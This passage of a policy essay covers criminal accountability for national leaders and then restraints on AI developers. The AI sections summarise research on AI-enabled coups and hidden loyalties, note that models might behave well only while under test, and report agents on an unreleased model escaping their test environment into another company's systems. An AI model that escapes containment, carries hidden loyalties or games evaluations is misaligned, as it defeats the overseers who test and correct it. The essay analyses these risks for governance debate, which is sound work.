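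That seven-year sentence, which became final in July 2026, also covers his failure to consult his cabinet properly before declaring martial law. In February, another court had given him life in prison for leading an insurrection. *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) reports that the presiding judge found that Yoon meant to paralyse the National Assembly and had tried to have political opponents arrested. Yoon has appealed, and the prosecution wants the death penalty. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* gives 26 January 2027 as the date for the ruling. He is also appealing a 30-year sentence over drone flights into North Korea, though the courts have acquitted him of lying under oath.

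In Brazil, a Supreme Court panel convicted Jair Bolsonaro in September 2025 of attempting a coup to stay in power after losing the 2022 election. It sentenced him to 27 years and three months. He began serving the sentence that November and later moved to house arrest because of his health. In November 2026, prosecutors asked the Supreme Court to reject his latest attempt to overturn the sentence. The Court was also due to start voting on 4 December on a law that could shorten sentences for the coup attempt. Mann (2026), in *Brazil Court Weighs Bolsonaro Sentence Law*, notes that upholding the law would not automatically cut any sentence.

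The French case comes closest to the American argument about official acts. On 30 November 2026, a Paris appeals court upheld Nicolas Sarkozy's five-year sentence for conspiring to get Libyan money for his 2007 presidential campaign. SocialMag's *Nicolas Sarkozy condamné à cinq ans de prison pour association illégale* (2026) reports that the court found he made a corrupt pact with the Libyan government once elected. In return for the money, he was to offer a state visit, nuclear cooperation and a review of a Libyan official's conviction for bombing an airliner. All three favours fell within a president's powers, so the court held that he was immune for the pact but could still be punished for the conspiracy. Sarkozy denies everything and remains free while France's highest court considers the case.

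If the judges are right about the facts, official-act immunity protected the more serious part of the scheme because Sarkozy, unlike a private citizen, had the power to deliver what he was selling, such as a state visit.

### A court where office is no shield

Under Article 27 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, an official position, including head of state, does not exempt anyone from responsibility for the crimes the court can try, such as genocide and crimes against humanity. Nor does immunity prevent the court from trying them. But Article 98 limits the court's ability to ask a member country to hand someone over if doing so would breach an immunity the member owes another country. The court's appeal judges ruled in 2019 that heads of state have no immunity before an international court, so members must arrest them when the court asks. Some governments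 and scholars reply that countries cannot use a treaty to remove the immunity of a leader whose country has not joined it.

Members of the International Criminal Court (ICC) have mostly failed to arrest sitting leaders wanted by the court. South Africa let Omar al-Bashir of Sudan fly home in 2015, although a South African court had ordered the government to keep him in the country. Jordan hosted him in 2017, Mongolia received Vladimir Putin in 2024, and Hungary welcomed Benjamin Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced that it was leaving the ICC. ICC judges found that all four countries had broken their obligations, but the court has no police and could do little. Uhuru Kenyatta did appear in The Hague while he was president of Kenya, but the prosecutor dropped the charges two months later, complaining that Kenya's government had withheld evidence.

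Former leaders have been easier to arrest than sitting ones. The Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and flew him to The Hague to face International Criminal Court charges over killings in his war on drugs. By then, the Duterte family had fallen out with his successor. The court's founding treaty treats sitting and former leaders alike, but a sitting leader usually controls the police who would have to arrest him.

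### The danger of partisan trials

Cases in Brazil give some support to Roberts's fear of partisan prosecution. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who beat Bolsonaro in 2022, had spent about a year and a half in prison on corruption convictions that the Supreme Court later annulled. Sergio Moro, the judge who first convicted him, went on to become Bolsonaro's justice minister, and the Supreme Court found that Moro had been biased. The panel of five judges in Bolsonaro's own case included Lula's former lawyer, Lula's former justice minister and a judge whom the plotters had allegedly planned to kill, and who was therefore, in Locke's terms, a judge in his own case. The evidence against Bolsonaro was still strong, and included testimony from former heads of the army and air force that he had discussed plans with them for staying in power.

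The study of immunity in 90 countries suggested that immunity may protect honest politicians where courts lack independence. But immunity for official acts gives limited protection against a vindictive successor, who can still look for a crime in a former president's taxes or business records. The American ruling also protects a president who tells the Justice Department to prosecute his enemies. Sotomayor thought the ruling could even protect one who fabricated evidence and insisted that the department use it.

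### Prison and the wish to stay

A leader who expects prison after leaving office may refuse to leave. Suppose a leader thinks an illegal attempt to stay would succeed with probability *s*. Success would give him power worth *V* and save him an expected punishment *P* for his past crimes. Failure would bring an additional punishment *F* for the attempt. He will try to stay if

*s*(*V* + *P*) > (1 − *s*)*F*.

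If *s* is 0.3 and *V* and *F* are both 100, he attempts a coup only if *P* exceeds about 133. Trials for old crimes can therefore push a guilty leader into a coup, as defenders of immunity fear. But if *F*, the punishment for a failed attempt, rises to 150, he leaves quietly unless *P* exceeds 250. If an immunity for official acts reduces *F* to 40, he attempts a coup even if he has committed no earlier crimes.

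The argument about clinging to office therefore supports leniency for past crimes at most. It is a reason to severely punish attempts to keep power, as South Korea and Brazil have done. The American ruling protects the wrong conduct, since it covered part of an alleged attempt to overturn an election. Deterrence also has limits. Yoon was not deterred even though South Korean courts had sent four former presidents to prison before him. Later presidents had pardoned all four, so he may have expected a pardon too.

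There is some evidence that fear of trial affects when leaders leave office. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders responsible for atrocities used to go into exile about as often as other leaders, but have done so much less often since 1998, the year of the Rome Statute and Pinochet's arrest. Promises of safety can help persuade leaders to leave. When Boris Yeltsin resigned in 1999, his chosen successor, Vladimir Putin, signed a decree the same day giving him immunity. But such promises are hard to rely on. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003, and three years later Nigeria gave him up for trial.

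### Delay, permission and special courts

Delaying prosecution until a leader's term ends spares a president the distraction of preparing for trial while governing. France does this and pauses the time limits for prosecution, so the president can still be prosecuted after leaving office. Delay does little to help a president act boldly, since he can still fear later prosecution, and it makes office more valuable to a guilty leader. South Korea reduces that danger by allowing a sitting president to be prosecuted for insurrection.

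Requiring a legislature's permission protects a leader from a single hostile prosecutor. Brazil needs two-thirds of its lower house to let a sitting president stand trial. In August 2017, only 227 of 513 deputies voted to let President Michel Temer face a corruption charge, and 342 were required. Temer needed only 172 deputies to support him or stay away, so the rule gives a leader's allies a veto that ordinary defendants don't have. Trump asked the Supreme Court for a similar rule, under which the Senate would have to convict a president before a court could try him. The justices rejected this, but the immunity they granted remains even after the Senate convicts, when Trump's proposal, as Sotomayor pointed out, would at least have allowed a trial.

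A special court can help prevent partisan trials if politicians do not choose its members, because it can provide judges with enough experience and standing to resist pressure from both the government and the public. France tries ministers for official acts before a court of twelve members of parliament and three judges. In 2016 it found a former finance minister, Christine Lagarde, guilty of negligence over a large payment to a businessman but imposed no penalty, and critics accused the politicians on the court of protecting one of their own. Brazil tried Bolsonaro in its highest court, so no higher court could correct its mistakes. A trial before ordinary judges chosen by lot, with a full right of appeal, would treat a former president more like other defendants and make it harder for his enemies to choose his judges.

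## Does control of a powerful technology change the case?

Yoon Suk Yeol needed soldiers to close South Korea's National Assembly, and prosecutors later needed police to arrest him. Rulers have always depended on other people. No one on earth could judge the absolute kings of Denmark, but they still needed clerks to write their orders and sailors to man their ships. The need for such people's cooperation restrains a ruler, though no constitution mentions it, and a technology that did their work would remove that restraint.

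### What a ruler borrows from his subjects

In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (translated 1942), written around 1550, the young French lawyer Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people would serve one man they had no reason to admire. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and that his subjects supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. He concluded that they could be rid of him without attacking him: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

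People keep serving a tyrant partly out of habit and partly because many of them profit. La Boétie described five or six favourites who share the tyrant's plunder, six hundred people who profit under them, and six thousand below them, until millions have some tie to him. He thought this chain protected a tyrant better than guards did, and noted that Roman emperors' own archers had killed more emperors than they had saved.

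Two centuries later, Hume reached a similar conclusion in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that the governed always have more force than their governors, so every government depends on the opinions that it is useful, that it has a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. Fear cannot replace these opinions altogether, because a tyrant's own strength "can reach but a small way" and he can frighten the public only if other people already obey him.

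La Boétie makes refusal sound too easy. Someone who refuses alone may go to prison while everyone else obeys, which is the coordination problem Weingast described. A ruler can also replace the people who refuse. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and other commanders carried out the order. But in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

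Refusal restrains a ruler most when he needs many people at once. If an order needs *n* people, and each independently refuses with probability *r*, the chance that everybody obeys is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If *r* is 5 per cent, an order that needs two people succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and one that needs fifty succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. In practice, soldiers watch one another, so their refusals are not independent, and few orders need everyone to comply. Still, a ruler who needs fewer people is generally less likely to be stopped by their consciences. Oil revenue already lets some rulers do without taxpayers, though they still need armies.

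### One person and the bomb

An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement. He may consult advisers but doesn't have to, and the defence secretary has no legal veto. Officers confirm that the order came from the president and pass it to the crews, who can launch land-based missiles within minutes.

The president's sole authority to order the use of atomic weapons began as a restraint on generals, keeping the decision with an elected civilian. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman told the army to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission.

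Its defenders now rely mostly on the need for speed. A Russian missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Once the military had detected the attack and briefed the president, he might have less than ten minutes to launch the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them, and no legislature could debate the matter in that time.

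The need for speed is a reason to let a president respond to an attack alone, but not to let him start a nuclear war alone at a time of his choosing. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a law that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Opponents reply that an enemy might be about to launch, and that American allies rely on the threat of first use. These are stronger objections to waiting for Congress than to requiring the agreement of one or two other officials, who could answer within minutes.

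Even retaliation can usually wait, because missile submarines at sea would survive an attack on the mainland. Acting in haste is also dangerous. In November 1979, a training exercise running on a warning computer made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a massive attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes by checking other sensors, but a president in a hurry could have acted before they did.

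The last restraint on a president who orders a nuclear launch is that the missile crews might refuse. According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, five crews control each squadron of fifty missiles, and any two of them can launch all fifty. If each crew had a 30 per cent chance of refusing, at least two would still obey about 97 per cent of the time. The designers wanted the missiles to work even after an attack had killed some of the crews, but the same design lets a president launch them when some crews refuse. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer in 1973, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

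Senior officers might also object. During Richard Nixon's last weeks in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. He had no legal authority to do this. Robert Kehler, a former head of the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would have refused an illegal order. When a senator asked what would have happened next, he said he didn't know.

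Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy whatever the launch procedure. In her reading, the American constitution restrained war by requiring Congress to declare it and the population to fight it, so a government needed the continuing consent of a great many soldiers. She also reads the Second Amendment, the right to bear arms, as a way of spreading military power through the population. Nuclear weapons let a handful of people kill millions without the consent of Congress or the population, and she concludes that countries must dismantle them.

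Scarry probably blames the bomb for too much. The United States has fought several long conventional wars since Congress last declared war in 1942. Conscripts who faced prison or a firing squad if they refused to fight gave little real consent. And a country that gave up its nuclear weapons alone would leave its people exposed to foreign rulers who had kept theirs. But she is right that a nuclear war takes far fewer people to fight. The Vietnam War needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers at a time, for years, and the draft gave their families a reason to oppose it, whereas a nuclear war could be over before most people knew it had started.

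However, nuclear weapons do little to help a president govern his own country. He can't use them to collect a tax or arrest a judge, so for nearly all the work of governing, he still needs people who could refuse to do it.

### Soldiers and clerks who cannot refuse

AI could eventually do the work of the soldiers and clerks as well. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in a country that now seems safe from coups. They mean systems that outperform human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

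They describe three main routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. People inside a developer could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which would go unnoticed as governments and armies adopted those systems. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and gain an advantage nobody else could match. The routes can combine. For example, a president might get exclusive access with help from a company's chief executive.

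A thousand soldiers can each decide whether to refuse an order, but a thousand copies of one AI model are likely to respond to it in much the same way. If AI replaces the soldiers, *n* in the formula above is therefore closer to one than to a thousand.

Davidson and his co-authors want to restore the possibility of refusal. They say developers should train their AI systems not to help anyone seize power, protect them from tampering, and let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties. Several parties should have access to the strongest capabilities. Governments should make their AI systems put the law before any official's orders, and armies should buy AI systems from more than one supplier.

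A machine that refused unlawful orders could be a better restraint than a soldier, because nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But it might also misjudge the law and refuse a legitimate order, and anyone able to retrain it could remove the refusal. Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards then applies to the people who control the training. Using several suppliers helps, since a usurper would have to corrupt more than one.

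The argument assumes that a usurper's AI would do what he wanted. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, doubts that anyone can yet guarantee this. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* quotes him as saying that no lab has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems keep to human values. It also reports that agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Someone planning a coup could not depend on an AI army that behaved this way.

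A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, adds that someone who seized power with AI would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it during the coup. This would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. That risk is a good reason for a cautious person not to try, but it offers everyone else little reassurance, since people who attempt coups often overestimate their chances.

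A second doubt is that AI can't yet replace an army's drivers and mechanics, or the farmers who feed it. The argument is about future systems, though physical work may take much longer to automate than office work. But a usurper would need only enough machines to make refusal futile, and the people he had not replaced might then obey out of fear.

### Is a company a ruler?

A software company doesn't usually have a ruler's lasting hold over people, because customers can cancel, competitors want their business, and a government can fine the company or break it up. Whether an AI company differs depends on which people we consider.

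| Person | Can they escape the company's power? |
|---|---|
| Subscriber | Yes, by switching to a rival |
| Business that has built its products on one company's model | Yes, but moving may take months |
| Employee | Yes, by resigning, though perhaps at a financial loss |
| Outsider whose computers the company's agents break into | No |

AI companies currently compete closely. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that treated its customers badly would soon lose many of them, unless it was so far ahead that its rivals' products were no longer real substitutes. Customers' ability to leave also doesn't protect people who aren't customers.

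Competition can even make outsiders less safe. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost". A company that takes precautions alone gives its rivals time to catch up. If companies agree to slow down together, antitrust law may restrain them. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit claiming that these companies made such an agreement and may have harmed paying subscribers. Antitrust law protects customers from companies that act together, but here it might also discourage companies from taking precautions that protect everyone else.

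The state can still overrule these companies. OpenAI (2025) announced in May that its nonprofit parent would keep control of the business, a decision it made after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Amodei has asked for more supervision, including government power to halt the development of dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, interpret such requests as an admission that the builders do not trust themselves to control what they make.

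The English East India Company shows the danger of relying too heavily on a state to restrain a powerful company. From 1765 it collected Bengal's taxes, and it had its own army. Parliament could regulate it, and took over its territories after the rebellion of 1857. But for decades Parliament had little reason to protect Bengalis, who had no vote, and the company kept collecting taxes through the famine of 1770. An AI company could similarly answer to the US government while people in other countries had no say in what it did. The government's own control would weaken if its army and civil service came to depend on the company's systems.

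An AI company today rules some people at most, and only weakly while it has close rivals. It could come to rule many more without passing a law or using force.

### When one pair of hands is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the strongest argument against spreading a powerful technology widely to avoid the dangers of concentrated control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one, but he thinks this may be luck, and we have no way to uninvent a technology.

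Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to make, so only states have built them. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could have released the same energy with some metal, glass and a battery. Even if nearly everyone were decent, some people would still use it to destroy cities.

This reverses the arithmetic of refusal. Suppose *m* people can each cause a catastrophe alone, and each has a probability ε of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

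1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If a million people have the means to cause harm with a powerful technology, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them will is about 63 per cent a year. Spreading power among many people therefore endangers us when any one of them can do the harm alone, although it protects us when the act needs the cooperation of them all.

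Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, no effective body governs the world, and people have a wide variety of motives, including a few who would welcome destruction. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

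Two of Bostrom's remedies are very intrusive policing and much stronger global government. He illustrates the first with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans for signs of forbidden work, and officers respond. He does not recommend building it now, and he acknowledges that such powers could serve a tyranny. But he argues that a society facing easy nukes might have to choose between something like this and ruin.

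The hypothesis is conditional, and nobody knows whether the urn contains a ball as bad as easy nukes. It also supports strong government more than unrestrained government. A state may need the power to inspect every laboratory, but that doesn't mean the chief inspector should be free from courts and elections. Controlling rare materials, as states do with enriched uranium, is much less intrusive than watching everyone. Bostrom's panopticon would be hard to restrain in practice, however, because it could find the organisers of any opposition, and a world government would leave people nowhere to flee. If software did most of the watching, its owner would need few informers. To accept the panopticon, we would have to think the public was more dangerous than the watchers, and Locke's lions give us some reason to doubt that.

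OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* rejects both a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions of people and one in which a single company or oligopoly controls the economy. But OpenAI's *Our principles* allows that people's empowerment may at times have to give way to some extent. SiliconANGLE reports that in August 2026 Altman worried that people frightened of losing control of AI may give up a lot of liberty for safety.

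### A few trusted people

Some people in the industry once gave an answer close to Plato's. In a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI published, Altman recalled that the company's founders had not known how AI would be built or used, but that many people could imagine an oracle telling scientists and presidents what to do. He wrote that a lot of people around OpenAI in its early days thought AI should belong only to "a few trusted people" who could handle it.

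Bostrom's argument gives this view some support, since fewer people with access means fewer chances for a murderer to be among them. But the trusted few would have had to be the right people and remain so for as long as they controlled the oracle. The letter doesn't mention how anyone would have selected or replaced them. The people most likely to choose them were already building the technology, so they would have been judging their own fitness to control it.

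Altman wrote that OpenAI now favoured "democratic AI", which would give everyone powerful tools and let users decide how ChatGPT behaves, within broad boundaries. He trusted humanity and expected the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". Wide access also suited a company that wanted many customers and needed hundreds of billions of dollars, though this doesn't make the policy wrong.

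Access to a tool does not by itself give users control over its maker. A ChatGPT subscriber may have no say in which models OpenAI trains or keeps to itself, and the company can change what he is allowed to do. In Pettit's terms, his freedom is something like that of a slave with a kindly master, except that he can switch to a rival company.

By September 2026, Altman was warning publicly about concentrated power. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he saw two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. He wanted a "narrow middle path" on which no single country or lab gained outsized power. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* reports that he has also described the choice as between a handful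 of companies controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and people holding power in a decentralised way.

Altman deserves credit for applying the warning to companies, since he runs one of the few that could do what he fears. But he does not give up any power by warning against its concentration.

### Good rulers who are not human

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond the question of which people should control AI and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

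Their reasoning depends on the difference between being good and being controllable. An AI is aligned if it wants what people want it to want. People control it if they could notice when it went wrong and stop it. To notice, they have to understand what it is doing, which they may be unable to do if it is much more intelligent than they are. Such an AI could run the world well, but people would have no way to check that it was doing so and no power to change what it did.

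This is almost exactly the position of a good queen whom nobody can remove. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes Altman making Pettit's complaint about such rulers more bluntly, but about AI: "I don't want to be a Labrador." A well-loved dog has food, shelter and affection, but its owner decides when it goes out.

A defender of AI rule could reply that a perfectly aligned AI would want people to stay in control and would step aside whenever they asked. Such an AI would resemble the Roman emperor who voluntarily submitted to the laws. People who can remove the AI only with its consent still depend on its goodwill. The objection would no longer apply if they could remove it against its will, because the AI would then be within their control.

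Someone who cares only about results will find this a poor reason to give up what a superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases. If the AI is perfect, limits can only make things worse. But people would always have to decide on imperfect evidence. Suppose they are 99 per cent sure that an AI is aligned. Under the earlier test for exempting a wise ruler, removing the AI's limits is justified only if the extra good it would do if it is aligned is more than a ninety-ninth of the harm it would do if it is not. That condition is hard to meet if the harm is permanent loss of control over the future.

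An AI's character might be easier to check than a queen's in one respect, because researchers can run copies of the AI through thousands of trials, which nobody could do with Shun. But a system that recognised a trial could behave well until it was over, as Shun could have done. Researchers also read the reasoning that models write out as they work, but Business Today reports that Brockman thinks this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Altman told Fortune, in remarks that Mint quotes, that he gets nervous when he hears that people think it is safe to continue training because their model is "a nice guy".

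Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence that would rise as safety measures improved and people grew more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts text, used alongside other tests. According to the report, the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

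In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, because a limit that rises with confidence doesn't restrain developers if they decide how confident to be. But it could restrain them if someone outside the companies set the thresholds and could stop any company that crossed them. Predicting text well is also an odd measure of whether people can control a system, which may be why the proposal adds other tests.

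People could also lose control without a machine seizing it. Altman and Brockman oppose a gradual handover, in which competitive pressure leads companies and governments to leave more and more decisions to AI. Each step might be sensible, since a firm that kept slower human managers could lose to one that used AI instead. Nobody would have chosen an AI ruler, and there might be no single moment when people knew to resist.

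An AI would differ from the queen in two more ways. The queen will die, and although her heir may be worse, her death at least gives the country a chance to change course. An AI need not age, and it could copy itself. The queen also depends on her subjects for food, so her power would end if they all stopped working for her, as La Boétie advised. An AI whose machines ran the farms and power stations could carry on without them.

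## What restrains those who control advanced AI?

Nobody has yet built an AI that could run our farms and power stations without us. In late 2026, people still run the companies that build the most capable systems, and those people face several kinds of restraint. The strength of each restraint depends on who can impose it, whether the company can undo it, and what happens if the company breaches it.

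| Restraint | Who imposes it | Can the company undo it? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policy | The company | Yes, by rewriting it | Criticism, and perhaps resignations |
| Board or trust | Founders and shareholders, sometimes with state officials | Sometimes, if enough shareholders or staff want to | Directors can dismiss the chief executive |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, by agreement | Yes, by ending the access | A critical report |
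| White House accord | The companies that signed it | Yes, by ignoring it | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | The state | No, but Congress could override it | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU's AI Act | The European Union | No, but it can keep its models out of Europe | Large fines, or an order to withdraw a model |

### Promises that a company can rewrite

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. Other leading companies followed with similar policies. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had also promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the detailed warning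 signs it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may only let more careless rivals take the lead. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so the new policy doesn't require a pause when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

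One company's safety practices can still influence others that compete for the same recruits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Employees can also refuse to work, like La Boétie's subjects. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. But a company needs its employees less as AI takes over their work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that by Anthropic's own index Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

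### Boards that can dismiss the boss

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Many of the employees stood to gain from a planned share sale. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board's legal power was not enough to make the dismissal last, which illustrates Hurwicz's distinction between the legal game and the true game.

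The directors may have been wrong to dismiss him, and they explained their decision badly. But their defeat shows that a board's power to remove a chief executive is a weak restraint if the staff and investors would rather follow him.

OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. This is stronger than a pledge, because OpenAI can't change the terms without involving the attorneys general. However, most directors sat on both boards at the start, so the Foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves.

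The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees have never fought a popular chief executive, so we don't know whether they would do better than OpenAI's board did.

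Since its stock-market listing on 19 November 2026, Anthropic has also had to answer to outside shareholders. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the listing raised a record $81 billion. These shareholders will mostly want profit, which may make caution harder. But a listed company faces legal penalties for misleading its investors, so some of what Anthropic says about itself is now more credible.

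### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every leading AI company admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

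People outside an AI company can't see much of what matters. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one using an existing model to answer questions, so any agreement to slow AI development would need somebody inside to check compliance.

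The best-known candidate is METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Tech Trenches reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained around 80 per cent of the speed-up. Outsiders could hardly have learned this otherwise. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must trust METR on much of this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, praises the companies for letting evaluators in but says they have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

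In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who teaches media and politics at George Washington University, doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. He points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are in place because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf argues that an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and that one who earns the same will owe the salary to people who have invested in the company.

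Some evaluators may already have ties to AI companies. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. This doesn't prove that anyone has softened a report, but a firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason to keep the client happy.

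Anthropic itself proposed a partial remedy in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that would require companies to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, with a rating and assignment system to stop them from shopping for a lenient one. Hiring an evaluator creates a financial tie, so it would be better for a regulator to pay the evaluators from a levy on the companies. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested something similar with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just under the legal limit, though the true figures were often higher. When the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully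 and the factories polluted less.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

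The accord provides several checks, but they are not fully independent of the company, which employs the internal team and chooses the auditor. The accord also sets no common method of testing. The auditor's task is narrow: to assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls could therefore pass if those controls worked as it intended.

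Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. It may still do some good. Six rivals have publicly accepted the same duties, so a company that sacked its auditor would find it harder to claim that no one else uses one. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against firms that deceive consumers, which might give a few of the promises some legal force. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

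### Laws already on the books

The European Union's AI Act is probably the strongest law that now applies to the leading developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. These powers are four months old, and there is little evidence yet of how firmly the Commission will use them. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A model that a company keeps for its own research may fall largely outside it, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model.

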